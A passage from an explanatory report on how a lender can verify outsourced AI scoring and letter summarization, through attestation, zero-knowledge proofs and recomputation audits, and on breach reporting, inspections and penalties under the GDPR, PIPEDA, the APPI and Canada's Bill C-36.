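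4. The lender's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash. The random number shows that nobody has replayed an old report.
5. If everything matches, the lender encrypts the letter with the public key, so that only the measured software can read it.

Large models usually run on a graphics chip (GPU), which produces its own signed report. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, also describes public logs that keep the reports and every change to the code. An auditor can use these logs to check in March what was running the previous November.

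A matching measurement only identifies the software. The attestation will still be valid if the published code saves every letter to a log, so somebody has to read the code and confirm that it keeps nothing. The measurement must also cover the model. If the software loads the model after the machine starts, it should first check the model file against a published hash.

The protected software can link the attestation to one applicant by signing a receipt that contains hashes of the input and output. Phala's *Private Inference* describes a commercial service that provides a receipt with every response and lets the customer check that receipt against a fresh attestation. If the explanation tool runs in the same protected machine, the receipt can cover the reasons too.

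### Confidential inference services in 2025 and 2026

Technology companies introduced this protection for consumers first. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too complex for its devices. According to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025), Google's version discards inputs and results after each session, so an attacker who breaks in later cannot obtain them.

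Services for businesses are newer. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, its service for running models on machines reserved for one customer. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish all the code that runs its models there, so that auditors can check whether the code logs or exports data. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), but has not announced a price.

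OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed how they monitor for abuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes an automated safety review that uses encrypted storage controlled by the customer. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's system, announced in September, keeps data in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Either arrangement would help a European lender, because a platform that stores prompts to enforce its own usage policy may be a controller for those prompts.

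The protection slows models down, by amounts that vary between tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports larger losses on the same type of chip. One model's output fell 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, and its average request took 21% longer. A larger model's output fell 17%, and its average request took 27% longer. The paper suggests initially reserving 15–25% extra capacity.

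Settings may explain part of the difference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models with the protection on and then off. On the newer B200 chip, the protection reduced throughput by 1–3% with good settings, but by 30–40% with standard software. Each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and bundling the commands removed most of the added time. Their company sells confidential computing and benefits from a low figure, but they ran both tests on the same machine. They measured speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

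None of this matters much for the lender's repayment model, which has three inputs and can run on an ordinary CPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that protected CPUs can be cheaper or more secure than protected GPUs.

### Where the hardware guarantee stops

In 2025 several academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the memory protection of widely used processors. In some cases they obtained the keys that sign attestations, which would let an attacker forge a report that passes all the lender's checks. Chip makers generally responded that their protection was not designed to withstand physical attacks. The lender therefore still has to trust whoever controls the building, which is easier with a large cloud host than with an unknown reseller.

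This also weakens the case for using confidential computing to solve the problem of data transfers to the United States. The host's ordinary staff may be unable to read a German applicant's letter, but an authority could try to compel the company that physically controls the machine.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a much more cautious design than most platforms that rent protected machines use. When Apple extended its service to Google's data centres in 2026, it decided not to rely on confidential computing alone. It also keeps a permanent ledger of approved hardware and, for components that could leak users' data if compromised, requires attestations based on at least two independent vendors.

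Data can also leak outside the protected machine, for example if a gateway decrypts the lender's request, copies it and encrypts it again for the model. Miller reports that Phala, which offers only hardware-protected inference, was apparently one of the three providers OpenRouter dropped. Three companies are too few to show that protected services are worse than others, and the incident does not establish that anyone broke the hardware. But a valid attestation does not prove to a lender that the whole service is secure. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust network operators and abuse-monitoring systems.

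### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, which does not reveal its secret inputs. Here the secret is the model. The method has three stages:

- **Commitment.** The platform publishes a short string calculated from the model's internal numbers. The string doesn't reveal the numbers, but the platform cannot later find a different model that fits it.
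- **Proof.** After scoring an application, the platform generates a proof that the committed model returns 0.58 for those inputs.
- **Verification.** The lender, or anyone else with the commitment, the inputs and the score, checks the proof with a small program. The chance that a false proof passes is negligible.

The commitment alone shows only that the platform used the same model every time. It can show that the model was version 4.2 only if someone the regulator trusts has recorded which commitment belongs to that version. In *NanoZK (2026)*, a system that proves each layer of a language model separately, the verifier checks the commitment against the model the provider announced.

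A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware, but it covers only the calculation. A platform could prove that it calculated every score correctly and still sell the applicants' data.

Generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model. *Bits Under ZK-LLM (2026)* measured this for GPT-2, a family of small language models from 2019, using 32 processor threads. *zkLLMPoT (2026)* reported times for models with up to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its method was designed mainly to prove that a developer trained a model correctly, and the times include only the operations its proofs cover.

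| Model | Parameters | Text length | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 16 tokens | 222 seconds |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| Smallest in *zkLLMPoT* | 125 million | 512 tokens | 16 seconds |
| Largest in *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds |

The two sets of times come from different proof systems and aren't directly comparable. Sixteen tokens is about a dozen English words, while 512 is enough for a short letter and its summary. At 131 seconds each, proofs for 4,000 letters a month would take about 145 hours. That might be feasible, but the models that platforms sell for such work often have far more than 13 billion parameters.

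### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A dishonest lender could refuse applicants with one model and explain the refusals with another. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system designed to prevent this. The lender commits to a model, then gives each applicant a decision, an explanation generated with LIME, and a proof that the explanation came from the committed model.

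LIME relies on randomly altered versions of the application, so a lender could rerun it until it got a harmless-looking explanation. In ExpProof, the lender commits to one random number and the applicant's software supplies another. The system combines the two to generate the altered versions, so neither side controls which versions it generates.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on small models, including neural networks with two layers of 16 units, using three datasets, two of them about credit. Generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof was at most 13 KB. Rounding the networks' numbers to suit the proof software lowered accuracy by about 1%. A version of LIME that starts from the nearest application with the opposite decision took almost five minutes.

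ExpProof cannot detect a model that its developer trained to make biased decisions and produce innocent explanations. Preventing that would require a proof of how the developer trained the model. A valid proof also shows only that the software followed the LIME procedure, not that LIME is the right method.

For the lender's letters, a counterfactual would be easier to prove than a LIME explanation because it needs only two runs of the model, while the test used 300 altered versions of the input for each LIME explanation. One proof would show that the model outputs 0.58 for three missed payments, and the other that it outputs at least 0.60 for two.

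A proof can also show that a developer trained a model under a fairness rule, without revealing the model or the data. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) built one for decision trees. Such a proof covers only the rule the developer chose. For example, the lender could prove that it approves applicants under 25 at nearly the same rate as others and still make twice as many data errors about them.

In Europe, these proofs that keep the model secret are more useful for convincing applicants than authorities or courts. Applicants have no right to see the weights, but under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that withholds its model as a trade secret must still show it to the authority or court.

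### Recomputing the results

An auditor can often check the scores with less computing by rerunning the model. With a copy of model 4.2, the auditor could recompute all 40,000 scores for a month within minutes on an ordinary computer. The platform should publish its hash-tree root before the audit so that it cannot adjust the records to fit the results. Because the auditor will receive applicants' data, even if only in coded form, a contract must limit how the auditor uses it.

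Recomputing every letter summary takes more computation, so the auditor can check a random sample instead. Suppose the platform secretly uses a cheaper language model for 40 of the 4,000 monthly letters, or 1%. A random sample of 300 would miss all 40 only about 4% of the time. If the platform did this for only four letters, the same sample would probably miss all four. The auditor should choose the letters only after the platform has committed to its records.

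Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest platform's summary may not match the auditor's word for word. The auditor can instead run the recorded summary through the model and check whether the model was likely to produce each word.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that avoids rerunning the whole model. The platform commits to every intermediate value of the calculation in a hash tree. The checker picks a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates only the values along it. The platform produces this evidence in milliseconds instead of minutes.

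In experiments, the check always detected a model that behaved very differently from the promised one, and several attempts to forge the intermediate values failed. These results are encouraging, but they do not mathematically guarantee that the check catches every kind of cheating, and a slightly altered model might pass. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a developer may not accept.

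### A combination for the lender

The methods prove different things, so the lender needs more than one.

| Method | Model used | Inputs used | Protected place | Explanation | Nothing else kept | Whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit or certificate | Rarely | Rarely | Partly | Rarely | Partly | Auditor |
| Attestation with a receipt | Yes, if measured | Yes | Yes | Yes, if made inside | Only inside the machine, and only if the code keeps nothing | Chip maker, host, people who checked the code |
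| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Whoever linked the commitment to the approved model |
| Recomputing | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | No | Yes | No | Auditor |
| Planted letters | No | No | No | No | Can reveal a leak, but not rule one out | Nobody else |

For the repayment model, the lender should have an independent auditor recompute all the scores once a quarter and test the counterfactuals in the refusal letters. If the lender looks up the credit files itself, the platform holds only coded numbers, so a wrong or unexplained refusal is a greater risk than a leak. The computing costs almost nothing, and the auditor might need two days each quarter.

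The letters are much more sensitive, because some describe illnesses. For these, the lender should use an attested service with zero retention, check the attestation automatically before sending each letter, and plant invented letters every month. If a summary costs two cents and protected hardware adds 25%, summarizing 4,000 letters a month costs €80 plus €20 for the hardware. Most of the expense is setting up the checks and having someone review the code.

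The lender also needs the platform's Type 2 report and certificates, because neither recomputing nor attestation covers staff training, backups or office security. Reading them takes a day or two a year.

The lender can do without zero-knowledge proofs for now, unless the model's developer refuses to let an auditor see the model. In that case the platform should commit to each model version in advance and produce proofs only for the 600 refusals that applicants contest each month. At ExpProof's 1.5 minutes per proof, this would take 15 hours on one server and cost €45 if the server costs €3 an hour. Proving all 12,000 refusals would take 300 hours and cost €900.

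### What no technical proof can show

A proof can confirm that an applicant ticked a consent box at 10:41 and that the platform scored her application a minute later. It can't show that she understood the form or had a real choice, which is what matters under the GDPR and PIPEDA. It also can't show that the purpose was fair, since a platform could produce a valid proof that its model had found the people most likely to borrow too much just before payday.

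Technical proofs also take the input data as given. For the applicant whose file contained a previous tenant's three missed payments, an attestation would show that the approved software ran, a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the committed model returned 0.58, and an auditor would get the same score, but the refusal would still be wrong. The credit bureau could sign its files, which would prove that the payment records came from the bureau but not that the missed payments were hers.

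None of the three laws gives attestations or zero-knowledge proofs special status, and no privacy regulator in the EU, Canada or Japan appears to have accepted either as sufficient evidence of compliance. A regulator may still consider them along with other evidence, since the GDPR does not prescribe how companies must demonstrate compliance. The Canadian regulators who investigated OpenAI interviewed its employees and tested ChatGPT themselves. The lender should therefore be ready to give officials the records, the old model version and a way to run it, and offer any technical proof as additional support.

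## Handling breaches, inspections and penalties

Regulators often ask for a company's records for the first time after a data breach. Suppose a faulty update on Monday 2 November 2026 causes the platform's gateway to log every request in full to a folder that anyone with the web address can open. An engineer notices a week later. By then the folder contains 9,300 applications: 4,800 from Germany, 3,000 from Ontario and 1,500 from Japan.

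The log should contain only coded numbers. It now also has the names and addresses that the lender sends to the fraud detector, and about 930 letters, some of which describe illnesses. Unknown computers have downloaded files 14 times.

### Who must report, to whom and when

| | GDPR | PIPEDA | APPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the lender must report | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | Real risk of significant harm to a person | Sensitive information, possible financial loss from misuse, a possible improper purpose, or more than 1,000 people |
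| Recipient | Data protection authority | Privacy Commissioner | The commission, or the agency that exercises its powers in that sector |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the lender becomes aware | As soon as feasible | Preliminary report in about 3–5 days; final report in 30 days, or 60 if somebody may have acted for an improper purpose |
| When the lender must tell applicants | High risk | Same test as for the report | Whenever it must report |
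| Platform's duty | Tell the lender without undue delay | None in the Act, so the contract must add one | Tell the lender, or report to the commission itself |

This breach meets all three tests. A fraudster could use the names, addresses and incomes to pose as the lender, so the risk to German applicants is high. Significant harm under PIPEDA includes identity theft and damage to a credit record. In Japan, the number of people affected, 1,500, is above the threshold, and a single letter about an applicant's medical history would also meet the test.

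If the logs had held only application numbers and the three inputs, the lender could reasonably conclude that strangers could not identify anyone. In Germany and Ontario it would then only have to keep an internal record of the breach. It would probably still have to report in Japan, because the lender can match the numbers to names.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 9 November, 09:00 | The platform closes the folder and saves the access logs |
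| 9 November, 15:00 | The platform tells the lender, which starts the 72 hours |
| 10 November | The lender establishes whose data leaked and assesses the risk |
| 12 November, 15:00 | Deadline for the German authority; the lender also reports to Canada's commissioner |
| 12–14 November | Preliminary report in Japan |
| By 13 November | The lender writes to the applicants and warns the credit bureau |
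| 9 December | Final report in Japan (8 January if the 60-day limit applies) |
| November 2028 | The lender may discard its Canadian breach record, after 24 months |

Weekends count towards the 72-hour reporting deadline. The lender can report what it knows and add details later, so it shouldn't wait for a complete investigation. Under German law, the authority may use a company's breach report to fine that company only if the company agrees, which removes one reason to stay silent.

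The lender warns the credit bureau because PIPEDA requires it to notify other organisations that may be able to reduce the harm. The bureau could flag the affected files so that other lenders check an applicant's identity more carefully.

The 72 hours normally start when the platform tells the lender, but the lender does not always get more time if the platform is slow. In December 2020 the Irish data protection authority fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 over a bug that had made some users' private tweets public. Its American parent, which acted as its processor, had recognised a possible breach by 3 January 2019 but did not alert the Irish company's data protection officer until 7 January. The authority held that the Irish company should have known by 3 January. The lender's contract should therefore set a time limit for reporting breaches, such as 24 hours, and name the person the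 platform must call.

### What would change

Japan's 2026 amendments, which are not yet in force on this point, could spare companies from telling each person about a breach. According to A&O Shearman, the commission's rules would have to designate that kind of breach as low-risk, and the company would have to protect people in another way. A leak of coded numbers might qualify, but a leak of names with medical letters almost certainly would not.

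Bill C-36 would keep Canada's harm threshold and the words "as soon as feasible". Its main change for platforms is in section 61 of the House of Commons text, which would require a service provider to tell its customer about any breach involving personal information, however small the risk. A platform that failed to do so could itself face a penalty.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would limit reports to high-risk breaches and extend the deadline to 96 hours. Until that becomes law, the lender must plan for 72 hours.

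### What an inspector can demand

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can order the lender or the platform to hand over information, audit either company, and enter its premises to examine equipment. Canada's Privacy Commissioner can compel witnesses and records, enter business premises and talk to staff in private. The commissioner may audit a company only if the commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe the company has broken the law. Japan's commission can demand reports and documents, inspect offices and question employees.

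None of the regulators can simply send inspectors into the platform's American office. They will usually ask the lender for evidence, and the lender then depends on its contract with the platform to get it.

Published decisions show which evidence companies tend to lack. In the Twitter case, the Irish authority also found that the company's internal record of the breach was not detailed enough to check whether it had reported on time. After Equifax's 2017 breach, Canada's commissioner found that Equifax Canada lacked an adequate written arrangement with its American parent, which held its customers' data, and did not properly monitor the parent's security. Equifax Canada agreed to supply outside security audits every two years for six years.

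A Japanese case shows the risk of relying on a contractor's word. In January 2024 the commission issued recommendations to two companies in the NTT group after a temporary worker had copied data on about nine million people over roughly a decade. When a client asked about a suspected leak in 2022, the companies said they had found none. Maintenance staff could connect USB drives to their computers, and nobody regularly checked the logs for suspicious copying.

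The lender should prepare its inspection file in advance.

| Item | Who has it | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Register, impact assessment and transfer assessment | Lender | Same day |
| Contract, list of sub-processors and audit reports | Lender | Same day |
| Breach record, with the time and reason for each decision | Lender | Same day |
| An applicant's provenance record, refusal letter and any review | Lender, if the platform writes the records to the lender's storage | One day |
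| Logs showing who opened or downloaded the files | Only the platform | Two days |
| History of the faulty update and staff messages about it | Only the platform | Two days |
| Model 4.2, its settings and a way to run it | Only the platform or the developer | Five days |
| Deletion records for backups and monitoring copies | Only the platform | Five days |

Routine deletion can destroy this evidence. If the platform keeps access logs for 30 days, it deletes the entries for 2 November on 2 December, a week before Japan's final report is due. On the first day, the lender should tell the platform to suspend deletion. The lender should also rehearse the whole exercise once a year with a randomly chosen application.

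Bill C-36 would give Canada's new commissioner additional powers to order a company to preserve information and to require it to pay for an outside expert's report on any compliance question. Most of the other investigative powers come from PIPEDA, according to the statement on the bill tabled in the House of Commons in August.

### What each law can cost

The table assumes that the lender has worldwide revenue of €1 billion, or C$1.6 billion at C$1.60 to the euro.

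| Law | Status | Maximum for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, duties such as security and breach reporting | In force | €20 million (2% of turnover) |
| GDPR, basic principles, individual rights and transfers | In force | €40 million (4%) |
| PIPEDA | In force | C$100,000 per offence, mainly for knowingly hiding a breach or obstructing an investigation |
| APPI | In force | ¥100 million, for disobeying an order or unlawfully supplying a database |
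| APPI surcharge | Enacted, not in force | The money received for the violation |
| Bill C-36, penalties | Bill | C$48 million (3%) |
| Bill C-36, fines for offences | Bill | C$80 million (5%) |

For smaller companies, the maximum fines are fixed amounts instead of percentages: €10 million and €20 million under the GDPR, and C$10 million and C$25 million under the bill. GDPR fines are often far below the maximum, as the German fines over unexplained refusals were. European authorities can also order the lender to stop scoring, which could hurt it more than a fine.

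PIPEDA is weak because the commissioner can only recommend changes, sign a compliance agreement or go to the Federal Court. In April 2019, the office published findings against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair, but it did not win a ruling that the company had broken the law until the Federal Court of Appeal decided the case in September 2024.

Under the current APPI, the commission usually recommends a change first and orders it only if the company does not comply. The criminal penalty for disobeying an order therefore rarely comes into play. A&O Shearman lists five conditions for the new surcharge:

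- The violation falls into a listed category, such as improper use of personal information or unlawful supply to a third party.
- The company received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
- It did not take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- The violation affects more than 1,000 people.

The exposed logs would not lead to a surcharge, because a security failure is not on the list and the platform earned nothing from it. If the platform instead sold the 1,500 Japanese applicants' details to a marketing company for ¥3 million, the surcharge would be about ¥3 million. That takes away the profit but adds no punishment, so a company that expected to escape detection half the time would still gain on average. Heavier criminal penalties for unlawfully supplying databases start on 17 January 2027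 and partly fill this gap.

Under Bill C-36, the commissioner would send the lender a notice with a proposed penalty or order, and the lender would have 30 days to ask the rest of the commission to review it. The lender would avoid a penalty if it proved it had taken due care, or if it was complying with an approved certification program that covered the provision in question.

The bill's list of penalties includes weak security, failing to report a breach and keeping data too long, but not violating section 63, the right to an explanation. If the lender would not explain an automated refusal, the commissioner could only propose an order. Knowingly disobeying an order that the commission makes after a review would be an offence, with a fine of up to 5% of revenue. Read literally, the offence does not cover an order that takes effect because nobody asked for a review, although the Federal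 Court could still enforce it. Parliament should close that gap because it makes ignoring a proposed order safer than contesting it.

### Who pays when the platform is at fault

European authorities can fine the platform directly. In 2022 the French authority fined Dedalus Biologie, a software supplier to medical laboratories, €1.5 million after a leak exposed almost 500,000 patients' data. Dedalus was a processor, but it had extracted more data than its customers asked for and failed to secure it properly.

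An authority may also fine the lender for its processor's conduct. The Court of Justice accepted in December 2023 that a controller can be fined this way if it was at least negligent, unless the processor acted for its own purposes or in a way the controller cannot reasonably have agreed to.

Applicants can sue for damages without waiting for a regulator. If the lender and the platform are both responsible, each owes the applicant the full amount under Article 82 of the GDPR, and the one that pays can recover the other's share. The lender avoids liability only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for loss of control over data alone. If all 4,800 German applicants received that sum, the total would be €480,000.

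The contract may determine who ultimately bears the cost. If the platform charges the lender €10,000 a month and validly caps its liability at a year's fees, the lender can recover at most €120,000 of a €480,000 cost and must pay the remaining €360,000. The lender should negotiate a higher cap for data breaches before it signs.

In Canada, the lender is accountable for data it sends to the platform, and applicants can take the lender to the Federal Court after the commissioner reports. In *Nammo v. TransUnion* (2010), the court awarded C$5,000 to a man who was refused a loan because a credit bureau had given the bank someone else's payment history. Bill C-36 would let people sue only after a finding against the company became final, a compliance agreement failed to compensate them for their loss, or a court convicted the company. Penalties under the bill would go to the government.

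Japanese courts also hold the company that collected the data responsible. After a contractor's engineer stole data on millions of customers of the education company Benesse, appeal courts in 2019 and 2020 ordered Benesse to pay claimants between ¥1,000 and ¥3,300 each. At the higher figure, the lender would owe its 1,500 Japanese applicants just under ¥5 million in total.

### The dispute over Canada's new regulator

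Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne has complained that he cannot fine companies or issue orders, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. Bill C-36 would create those powers but give them to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. According to Gowling WLG, the cabinet would appoint the commission's five full-time members, one of whom would serve as the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. A separate bill, C-34, would establish the commission and have it police social media as well. Dufresne's office would continue to oversee the federal government.

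Officials argue that privacy and technology regulation overlap. Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* cites their example of children's data, which raises questions about both privacy and the design of online services. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's New Privacy Regulator* describes a move from "ombuds-style oversight" to binding enforcement, as part of a more integrated approach to digital issues. A company running a children's chatbot could then deal with one regulator instead of two.

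Geist (2026), in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator*, objects that the commission would be overloaded. BetaKit also quotes him as saying that Canada has no precedent for such a regulator and that other countries usually give data protection to a dedicated independent body. In Law Bytes' *Episode 275*, David Loukidelis, a former privacy commissioner of British Columbia, calls the transfer unnecessarily risky.

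OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* objects that the commission would report to the AI minister, who is also trying to attract foreign investors. It overstates the minister's control, because companies could appeal penalties and orders to the Federal Court. But the cabinet would choose the commission's members, and the bill would require them to consider economic growth and innovation when they enforce privacy law. Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne, by contrast, is an officer of Parliament.

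The critics have the better argument on the transfer itself. Parliament could give Dufresne's office the power to fine and issue orders, and the two regulators could cooperate on children's data. The bill already provides for such cooperation with the competition and broadcasting regulators. The new structure separates the commissioner who investigates from the members who review the result, but they would all belong to the same small commission.

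IAPP's *Canada's Bill C-36 introduces privacy reforms, enforcement changes* reports that Dufresne has welcomed the stronger enforcement powers but has not said whether he supports losing oversight of the private sector. BetaKit reports that setting up the commission could take up to 18 months after the bill becomes law, and that PIPEDA and Dufresne's office would keep their roles during the transition.

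The outcome also matters in Europe, because the EU considers a regulator's independence when it makes adequacy decisions. If the EU withdrew Canada's adequacy decision, the lender would need another legal mechanism to send a German application to a server in Toronto.
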